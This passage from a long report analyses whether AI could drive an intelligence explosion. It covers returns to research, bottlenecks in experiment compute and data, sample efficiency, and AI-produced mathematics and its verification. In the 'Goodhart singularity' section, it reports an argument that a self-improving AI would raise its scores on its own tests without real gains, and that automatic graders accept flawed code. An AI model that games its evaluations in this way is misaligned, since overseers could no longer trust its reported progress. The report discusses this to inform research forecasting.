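where F is research effort, φ and λ describe how progress responds to past improvements and to effort, and θ is a constant. In Davidson's view, efficiency multiplies both experiments and AI researchers by A. With constant returns to scale, F is then also multiplied by A, and

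dA/dt ∝ A^(φ+λ).

Progress accelerates if φ + λ is greater than 1, whatever the value of σ. But if only near-frontier experiments count, greater efficiency reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the leading models by the same factor, so the two effects cancel out. If σ is also below 1, F has a ceiling, and progress accelerates only if φ alone is greater than 1. With φ that high, a fixed team of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

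### What small experiments can predict

AI researchers often predict how a large model will perform by training a series of small ones and extending the trend. Chan and colleagues note that these predictions can start from very small models. Davidson points out that over the past decade training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Researchers could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithms kept improving.

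But researchers can't tell from a trend in overall performance which new ideas will work at a larger scale. Josephson found in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and check. Gundlach and colleagues reached a related conclusion by retraining older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, most of which depended on the size of the model. Tadepalli reports that only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of size. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves a lot of compute in large training runs but fairly little in small ones.

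This weakens Davidson's historical argument. Algorithms may have kept improving despite fewer near-frontier experiments because training runs kept growing, which made each new idea more valuable. During a software intelligence explosion the chips would stay the same, so training runs would mostly stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until someone builds more chips.

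No one yet knows how much AI could improve small experiments. Researchers might find a better way to tell from small models which ideas depend on model size, and AI could help them look for it.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Even with plenty of experiments, an intelligence explosion could fade because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Progress therefore speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

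*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, estimates r from the history of three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, but the interval runs from 0.73 to 2.09, so values below 1 are plausible. An earlier estimate for computer chess was 0.83.

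Chan and colleagues calculate what these values would mean for the speed of an explosion. They write

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is research effort, λ is the effect of adding more of it, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If E grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so acceleration requires r = λ/β to be greater than 1. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(−0.39), or 76%, as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the time for nine doublings is

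4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then software would be improving more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's progress would take about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 looks too high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1, since people working in parallel repeat some of each other's work. Keeping the same r but setting λ to 1 lengthens the 17 months to about 23, so the conclusion still holds. An error in r would change the result much more. Compute grew rapidly during the period the historical data cover, so some gains credited to research may have come from bigger training runs, which Chan and colleagues say would make r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training, which could make r too low. The calculation also assumes that neither compute nor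 data runs short.

Davidson and Houlden simulated the whole process in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They assumed that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more compute, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of improvement at its recent rate to match three years of overall AI progress. They held the compute for experiments constant, and put the chance of fitting more than three years of overall progress into less than one year at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%.

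### Tasks that AI can't do and training runs that take months

These calculations assume that AI does all the research. If people still have to do some of it, their part could become the bottleneck. Davidson and three co-authors show in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth could still become explosive if automation advances quickly enough in both software and hardware. Chan and colleagues cautiously conclude that hard tasks need not prevent an explosion, but they add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they would slow the rest.

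Tadepalli (October 2026) models the partial automation of AI research. He separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. In his model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. Capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks without adding any AI researchers to do them.

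Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff, which gives a return of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do, and arrives at a return of 3.45. Both returns have to be above 1 for an explosion. When he varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both were above 1 in 49% of cases. He doesn't treat that figure as the probability of an explosion, because the data are poor and mostly describe the past.

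Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. The estimates of its growth in his sources differ by more than a factor of ten, and knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result. But the model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out the compute for experiments, as Tadepalli stresses, so the 49% doesn't account for the objection that Davidson, and Whitfill and Wu, examined.

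The time each experiment takes is a separate problem. A leading training run can take three months or more, however many researchers are waiting for the result. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that capability can't head towards infinity at a finite date unless the time for each cycle of the feedback loop quickly shrinks towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential if cycle times don't shrink this way, and even exponential growth can be fast. If each new model takes three months and is ten times as efficient as the last, efficiency rises 10,000-fold in a year.

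Companies could also shorten the wait by improving an existing model several times between major training runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that efficiency gains could make the runs progressively faster too. If training became ten times as efficient, a model that once took three months to train could be matched in nine days. But a company in a race may prefer to train for three months anyway and get a better model. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much long runs slow progress.

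### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these unknowns by asking how much each improvement in AI currently speeds up AI research. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without more people or chips. In their model this requires

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1.

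The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year, so the paper sets the first factor, the return to research, at 1. It estimates the last factor at 6.5. For the three factors to multiply to at least 1, the middle one must be at least 1/6.5, meaning that each point on the index must add at least about 15% to research effort.

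To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the first gave engineers no help and that later models made engineers four times as productive, a figure reported by Anthropic's staff. This gives (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold over the same 16 points. The true figure is probably below 9% per point, since the fourfold gain is likely an overestimate and engineers' work is only one part of research.

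The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. For example, if the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the recent rate would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve go up to tenfold a year, and using that figure and changing nothing else would cut the threshold to about 7%.

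Two of the co-authors write in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that the calibration is very loose. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Measurements that could settle it

Historical data can't easily separate the effects of researchers and chips, because companies increased both at once. Ho and Whitfill argue that the best way to get better evidence is to run experiments on AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and experimental compute to their research teams and compare their progress. These experiments would be cheaper with AI labour than with hired people.

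The increase in labour would have to be large. The table in the first section shows that a tenfold increase has nearly the same effect whether ρ is −0.2 or 0, so a real company could hardly tell the two apart. A thousandfold increase would make the difference clear. The companies would also have to count the chips that run the AI researchers, or they would mistake extra compute for extra labour.

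Another experiment could test whether small training runs are enough to identify improvements. Researchers could take 100 proposed improvements, rank them using very small models, and test a random selection in runs close to full size. If the rankings mostly matched the results of the larger runs, AI companies could find improvements with a small fraction of their chips. If the rankings were useless, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate would look much more realistic. The full-size runs would be expensive, but companies already do many of them and could publish how well their smaller tests predicted the results.

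Surveys would be cheaper still, and Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending between employing people, running experiments and running AI researchers. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI researchers, although this determines how many they have.

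## Could a shortage of data stop an intelligence explosion?

AI research needs data as well as chips, and the supply of human-written text, from which language models have mostly learned, is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public text good enough for training, allowing for some repeated use. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of 2024 continued, training sets would become as large as this entire stock between 2026 and 2032. The early end of that range looks realistic, since the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

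A company can also run short of data in other ways. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson distinguishes three kinds of shortage:

- **Quantity.** The company needs more data like the data it has, such as more encyclopedia articles.
- **Quality.** It needs better examples of a skill that its data already show, such as an expert's solutions to hard problems instead of a student's.
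- **Coverage.** It needs examples of skills that its data don't show at all, such as how to operate a particular factory machine.

Davidson concludes that shortages of data would slow a software intelligence explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating. He would be surprised if these shortages made it take more than twice as long. He is less confident about the earlier stage, in which AI learns to do AI research. There is plenty of code to learn from, but very little data on how a good researcher decides which idea is worth testing.

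### Progress without more data

Training sets have grown exponentially for years, and a sceptic can argue that progress will falter when they stop growing. Davidson replies that forecasts of an explosion extrapolate software progress, which means reaching the same ability with less compute and less data. More experiments don't require more data either, because researchers can reuse the same data. If he is right, a limited quantity of data would neither delay an explosion nor stop it from accelerating.

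A shortage of data could matter because much of past software progress may have come from better data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data had a much larger effect than most new algorithms. Anson Ho makes a similar case in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is that software becomes about ten times as efficient each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their algorithms don't look very different. Ho attributes much of the gain to data, and some to the few innovations that work better in larger models.

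For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and a collaborator took a published model design and a public dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. But the largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a fifty-millionth of what a leading model uses, and small models probably benefit more from carefully chosen text than large ones do. The tests were also fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions.

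Most of the datasets were different selections from the same copy of the web. If better selection produced much of the past progress, forecasters are extending a trend that can't continue forever on a fixed stock of text. Davidson's reply is therefore right about the quantity of data, but the problem then becomes its quality. AI could speed up the selection, since researchers can test a dataset on a small model, but it would still be selecting from what people have written.

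### Better examples than people can give

Companies now pay for data close to the best that people can produce. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at about $150 an hour, to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the bankers, it will learn little from their examples. Davidson calls this level the human-quality ceiling. Above it, AI would have to make its own examples, which takes more thinking and therefore more compute.

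He gives two reasons why quality could keep improving. First, AI can produce better work by thinking for longer, and later models can learn to produce that work more quickly. Second, setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so AI can practise on problems that nobody has solved.

His main argument is that losing human experts as a source of data would slow every step by about the same factor. In his example, AI that starts at human level would normally take 4 months to become somewhat superhuman and another month to reach superintelligence. Without the experts, the two steps would take 6 months and 1.5 months. Both take 50% longer, so the second still takes a quarter as long as the first.

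The result depends on the handicap staying constant. Suppose that each step would normally take a fraction q of the time of the one before, and that the handicap grows by a factor g per step. Each step then takes qg times as long as the one before, and progress stops accelerating once g exceeds 1/q. For q = 0.76, the value used in the earlier calculation of an explosion's speed, that limit is about 1.32, so a handicap that grew by a third at each step would end the acceleration.

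Nobody has measured g. It might stay near 1 in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer however advanced it is. It could be larger where experts have to judge the work, because their judgments become less reliable as AI moves further beyond them. However, Davidson mentions that data quality may have been getting gradually harder to improve for years. If so, past rates of progress already include that drag, and the drag would stop growing once AI had passed the ceiling.

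### Techniques that nobody has written about

Davidson expects that the first AI to match human researchers will still learn less efficiently than they do, but will make up for it with speed, numbers and an enormous amount of reading. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a few papers by the inventor won't be enough for a model that needs thousands of examples. AI could therefore match people at using existing techniques but fall behind them at using the ones it invents.

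Davidson calls this a paradigm tax. AI could overcome it by generating its own library of examples or by finding a way to learn from fewer. Every new technique would start without such a library, so he again expects the handicap to be about the same at each step, and to disappear once AI can learn a technique from a short description.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised the more serious possibility that research can't accelerate at all until AI learns about as efficiently as people. Good judgement about which experiments to run comes from experience, which is always scarce at the frontier because the frontier keeps moving. In that case, AI's inefficient learning would prevent an explosion from starting. The usual estimates of returns to research wouldn't reveal this, because they come from decades when human researchers supplied the judgement.

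### Learning every other job

After an intelligence explosion, AI would be superb at AI research but would still lack data on most other work. With today's methods, a company might need millions of recorded examples for every job, which could take decades to collect. Davidson argues that AI would by then have invented a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. If 1,000 people in each occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience of each job.

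At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 670,000 hours per job. Patel writes that millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended tasks, so recording people at work would achieve little without the better algorithm.

Companies may also refuse to share their data. Davidson thinks an AI company could afford to pay them well, or could train a separate AI for each company that its competitors couldn't use. But he gives an example in which a deal fails even though everyone could gain. Three companies in the sandwich industry each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data, total profits rise to $9, or $3 each if split equally. If only two sell, total profits rise to $5, but the third company takes $4 of that because it controls the only data the AI lacks. Each company therefore has a reason to hold out. Davidson still guesses that in competitive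 industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion, so the delay would happen only once, after the explosion.

### How much more data do models need than people?

Davidson's answer about jobs assumes a very large improvement in sample efficiency. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) estimate a child's early language input at 10 million to 100 million words, compared with 1 trillion to 10 trillion for many modern models. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares about 100 million words for a 13-year-old with 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3, a ratio of about 150,000.

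Feng and his colleagues also trained small models on transcripts of what children aged 6 to 36 months heard in their daily lives, recorded on video in 20 English-speaking families. On average, a model trained on one family's speech picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 55% of the time. With all 20 families, or 2.8 million tokens, the score rose to 67%. On everyday knowledge, such as which of two events is plausible, the models scored 50%, the same as guessing. The experiment isn't a fair comparison between models and children, because even the combined transcripts contain fewer words than one child hears, and the models couldn't see or touch anything.

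Such comparisons may exaggerate the gap. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that several factors together explain most of it. Evolution gave people useful assumptions about the world, for example, and AI companies train fairly small models on huge amounts of data. Many comparisons also set an experienced person against an untrained network. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after more than 15 years of seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that no existing algorithm could learn to drive that way, even after 18 years' worth of videos, books and virtual worlds. Patel adds that people born blind or deaf miss most of this sensory data but are just as intelligent.

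Larger models learn more from each example, but not by nearly enough. A widely used formula from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla gives the prediction error as

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. When a company divides its compute optimally between model size and data, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The fitted exponents were about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, so the model-size term is 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the model-size term, and it could then reach the same loss with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. That is far short of a factor of 150,000. If the formula holds well beyond the models it came from, matching people will take a different method of learning.

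### Would a better learning algorithm transfer?

Davidson mainly argues that learning algorithms transfer between domains much better than trained models do. AlphaZero's algorithm produced top players of both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works well on images, sound and robot control. Human brains evolved for survival on the savanna but can also learn string theory. An efficient learning algorithm that AI developed on digital tasks would therefore probably work on physical and commercial ones.

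AlphaZero and the transformer are good evidence that a method can work in a new domain, but weaker evidence that it will need little data there. AlphaZero played more than 40 million games against itself to learn chess, and DeepMind had to train a new network for each game. When Google researchers applied the transformer to images in 2020, it did slightly worse than older designs after training on about a million images. It overtook them only when trained on 14 million to 300 million images. The older designs had built-in assumptions about images that were useful, and the transformer had to learn these from examples.

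This fits the argument in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* that efficient learning depends largely on what the learner already knows. A language model has read a great deal about office work, so with a better algorithm it might need few examples to learn an office job. It would start out knowing less about how a cable feels just before it slips out of a gripper.

Davidson's best example is the brain, because people can learn unfamiliar subjects such as mathematics from little data, even though evolution didn't select for them. An AI company, unlike evolution, could aim for broad transfer and measure it. Davidson suggests developing an algorithm on some digital tasks, then testing it on very different ones, such as computer games, accounting software and old government IT systems, along with a few physical tasks. But the brain evolved in a physical and social world, so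 it doesn't show that an algorithm developed on digital tasks would work in that world.

### Practice with automatic marking

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code provides some evidence about how far trained skills carry over to other tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Whether the same algorithm would work on other tasks is a separate question, but if the skills carried over widely, companies would need less data for other jobs.

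In 2025 Maggie Huan and her colleagues examined more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little at other tasks. They then trained one base model on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning improved it across many kinds of task, while training it to imitate worked solutions often damaged its general abilities. The same year, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues compared six subjects and found that reinforcement learning on other subjects improved performance in mathematics, code and science, but that logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables needed their own training data for substantial gains. Cheng's group attributed this to how often each subject appears in pretraining text. Transfer seems to work best where data coverage was already good.

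Both groups used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and most of their tasks had answers that a computer could check. Their results provide little evidence about skills such as negotiation or management.

The companies' spending suggests that transfer is still limited. They buy large numbers of training environments, which are programs where a model practises a task and receives a score. One supplier, Mechanize, describes an engineer spending a week on an environment to fix a single failure. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Millidge took the need for so much hand-made material as a sign that models still lack a general ability to learn. But a company might buy direct practice even if skills transferred fairly well, because practice is more reliable than transfer. The supply of environments is also hard to increase quickly. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory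 Labs builds them, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that there are only so many top experts to hire, and that rushing the work produces "slop".

### The Goodhart singularity

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks better learning algorithms wouldn't solve the problem. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that becoming good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data for their models to practise most things. There is a huge public archive of code, but no comparable record of how people close an investment deal or negotiate with an armed group. The internet mostly contains descriptions of these activities and advice about them. Learning from those, he writes, is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

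AI could try to simulate the missing practice, but Reed doubts that it could tell whether its simulations were any good. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. He argues that an AI improving itself in an isolated data centre would keep raising its scores on its own tests without becoming much better at the work. His evidence comes from programming, where automatic checks are most reliable. He writes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the coding test SWE-bench. He extends the argument to learning algorithms, saying that the AI couldn't tell which of two algorithms was better without a realistic set of problems.

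Davidson's plan to test algorithms on unfamiliar digital tasks partly addresses this. An algorithm that had only adapted to its developers' tests would probably do badly on accounting software it had never seen. But digital tasks tend to give quick results and clear scores, and the AI can restart them at will. A company that enters a new market may wait years to find out whether it was a good idea, and can't try again under the same conditions. Success on many digital tasks would therefore be encouraging but not conclusive. Researchers could learn more by developing an algorithm only on mathematics and code, then leaving it unchanged and measuring how many hours of real practice it needed to learn a trade.

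Reed's argument is strongest against an AI that is cut off from the world, but the leading AI companies' models already work for millions of customers, although many business customers forbid training on their data. Reed accepts that AI could learn other skills through use in the economy, but only at the pace of customers, contracts and real projects. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, collecting the first data would take months, the first attempt at using the data would fail, and such delays could add several years. Davidson expects the same kind of work to take about a year in competitive industries. Neither has much evidence for the estimate, but they disagree mostly about how long it would take to get from superhuman AI research to broad superhuman ability. Reed's argument doesn't rule out rapid progress in AI research itself, where a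 company can check on its own whether a new model works better.

### What people know and what nobody has measured

People already know much of what the missing data would teach an AI. An experienced machinist can hear when a cutting tool is wearing out, and a lawyer knows which clauses the other side will accept. AI could learn these things by watching or asking them, and would need to do less of both if it were better at learning.

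Other data are missing because nobody knows the facts. A camera in a pharmacologist's laboratory won't record whether an untested compound harms the liver. Reed thinks customers' preferences are often unknown too, since people may not know whether they want a new product until someone offers it at a price. A thousandfold gain in sample efficiency makes each observation more useful, but it doesn't help when there are no observations.

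Even with observations, chance sets a minimum. Suppose a new drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. The probability of seeing at least one case among n patients is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n,

which reaches 95% at about 30,000 patients. No learning algorithm can lower that number by counting cases of liver failure more cleverly. A very capable AI could look for a more common warning sign, such as raised liver enzymes, and might then need far fewer patients. But it could rely on the sign only because doctors had already measured, in other patients taking other drugs, how often raised enzymes lead to liver failure.

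## How much of scientific discovery waits on experiments?

Most sciences depend on experiments more than mathematics does and less than pharmacology does. Stating a mathematical problem, searching for a proof and checking it require no measurements, so a computer can do all of the work. In pharmacology, a computer can do part of the work, but researchers then have to wait for the results of tests on cells, animals and patients.

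### Mathematics after October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. According to DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and the manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results. An average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The 372 are about 9% of the problems the model tried.

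OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that it did so for 300 main results across 719 manuscripts, or 42%. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI had withdrawn the other three manuscripts after one day, because a sign error in one also invalidated the two that depended on it, and had revised 14 more.

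Outside review has been slower. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

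Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the claim in the paper. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection where the manuscript requires a two-dimensional object but the Lean version omits that requirement. People make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them.

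Checking has therefore become the slow step. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Its model took 88 hours to find the solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint. Almost two months later mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the formal proof, written in Lean, differs from the proof in the paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI is also withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, while five physicists check whether it is correct.

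The October release shows the imbalance more clearly. At three hours each, the 372 results took about 1,100 hours of computing, not counting the problems the model failed to solve. If checking each result took a specialist only two weeks, one person would need about 15 years to check them all. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the release "industrial pollution" and argue that mathematics depends on a limited supply of human attention.

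AI can do some of the checking as well. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI referee, OSVerify, that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify also found an error that broke a repaired proof, after three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex had found nothing wrong with it. Software can also reduce what people must read. LeanReviewBench reports that, for one large Lean project, a tool picked out 14 of 227 linked definitions and statements for a person to compare with the mathematics. None of this needs a laboratory, so more AI could relieve the shortage of checkers.

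Human understanding may take longer. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had removed technical difficulties from his work, but that he didn't know whether anybody understood it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expects uses to follow once mathematicians have understood the ideas, unless people leave the understanding to AI as well. If AI does most of the research, it could build on a correct theorem that no person understands.

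Some problems have answers that are easy to check, and progress on them has been fast. In the degree–diameter problem, mathematicians look for the largest network in which no point has more than a given number of links and no two points are more than a given number of steps apart. A computer can check a proposed network by measuring the distances. A public table lists the record for 126 combinations of the two limits. DeBardeleben counted 192 record replacements in 2026 up to 7 October, spread over 80 of the combinations. He cautions that the table's history is incomplete and that the count doesn't show that AI caused the increase. The count also doesn't measure how much each record improved. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that when mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, it improved slightly on the best known answer in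 23 and matched it in 36.

### The scarcity inversion

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls this kind of change a scarcity inversion. He assumes that AI becomes better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that needs only a computer, and asks what would then limit science. His answer is selection, physical access, validation and institutional choice.

He illustrates them with a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations reduce these to 40. The programme selects six to make, but there is only enough instrument time to measure two. Someone has to validate the measurements against calibration records and the sample's history before anyone can call a composition a success. A project leader may then have to choose between the most informative candidate and the one most relevant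 to an urgent mission. Faster thinking could increase the number of proposed compositions to ten million, but there would still be only enough instrument time to measure two.

More thinking may also stop producing new ideas. DeBardeleben cites a system by Pal and colleagues that generated hypotheses by linking concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds it was still adding concepts and connecting them in new ways, but the new concepts took it no further from its starting point. He suggests that at some stage an experiment may be more useful than another round. This is evidence from only one system, and a more capable one might keep finding new ideas for longer.

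DeBardeleben raises the serious objection to his own argument that capable AI should make selection and validation easier too, because both involve reasoning. He replies that some tasks depend on things reasoning can't supply. A model can't use a measurement that nobody has made, and authority and public legitimacy have to come from an institution.

This reply is convincing about measurements, but it leaves a much narrower limit. If AI can choose experiments well and analyse the results reliably, selection and validation will be scarce only where they need new measurements. The mathematical evidence supports this, since AI is already taking over part of the checking. Institutional choice is a different sort of limit, because an institution can change its rules much faster than it can build another instrument. DeBardeleben argues that giving an AI control of an instrument doesn't make the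 AI responsible for the outcome, so some decisions still need an accountable person. Even so, a laboratory could decide tomorrow to let AI book its instruments without approval, though that might be unwise.

### Multiplying productivities and adding up delays

Three economists, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: generating a question, finding an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. In their model the productivity of science, ω, is the product of the productivities of the four stages:

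ω = α × β × γ × δ.

The stock of ideas, A, then grows at the rate dA/dt = ω × A × S, where S is the number of scientists. In the running example, a team looks for a small molecule that binds to a faulty protein. In this example, α is the chance that the team finds a question in a given period, β measures how well it searches for ideas, γ is the chance that a molecule it designs passes the test, and δ is the number of tests each scientist can do per unit of time.

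Suppose a team tests 100 molecules a year and 1% of them work, so it finds one working molecule a year. If AI raises the success rate to 10%, the team finds ten a year with the same laboratory. Improving one stage tenfold has raised output tenfold, although the other three stages haven't changed.

Amdahl's law gives a very different result. Suppose instead that a project has four consecutive stages of three months each. If one stage becomes ten times faster, the project takes 9.3 months instead of 12, a speedup of 1.29 times.

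Multiplication gives the increase in successes per year for a laboratory that runs a steady stream of tests, such as one that screens catalysts. Amdahl's law gives the time saved on a single chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before, such as developing a vaccine against a new virus. Both can apply to one project. In the earlier example of a simulator that picks out promising drugs, the laboratory needed a twentieth as many tests per success, but it saved no time if it had already been running all the tests at once.

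γ is a probability and can't exceed 1, so a team whose designs already work 10% of the time can gain at most a factor of ten from better designs. After that, it can find more molecules only by asking more questions, having more ideas or doing more tests. Agrawal and his colleagues also assume that a test gives a definite answer, and they expect human judgement to remain necessary, so their model is a better guide to the next ten years than to a superintelligence.

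Fields differ in what they have to do outside the computer and in how long it takes:

| Field | Work a computer can do | Work outside it | Time for the outside work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | All of it | None | None |
| AI research | Nearly all, including experiments | Making chips | Months to years |
| New materials | Proposing and screening candidates | Making and measuring samples | Often days or weeks |
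| New drugs | Choosing targets, designing molecules | Tests in cells, animals and people | More than 10 years |
| Particle physics | Theory and data analysis | Building colliders and running them | 18 years from approving the Large Hadron Collider to finding the Higgs boson |

These times exclude waiting for computers, such as the months that a large training run can take.

### How long a new drug takes

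Drug development has better records of time and failure than almost any other kind of research. The table below combines two analyses. In 2010, Steven Paul and his colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated figures for the stages before human trials. The American trade association BIO and its partners measured the later stages for 2011 to 2020. Phase I trials mainly test safety in a small number of people, Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials test it in much larger groups.

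| Stage | Years | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule that acts on the target | 1.0 | 80% |
| Developing it into a lead | 1.5 | 75% |
| Improving the lead | 2.0 | 85% |
| Preclinical safety tests | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase I | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase II | 3.6 | 29% |
| Phase III | 3.3 | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 | 91% |

Developing a drug takes 16 years in total, not counting the research that identified the target. Human trials take 9.2 of those years, or 57%. About 8% of the drugs that enter trials reach the market. The failure rate is highest in Phase II, where drugs usually fail because they don't help patients enough.

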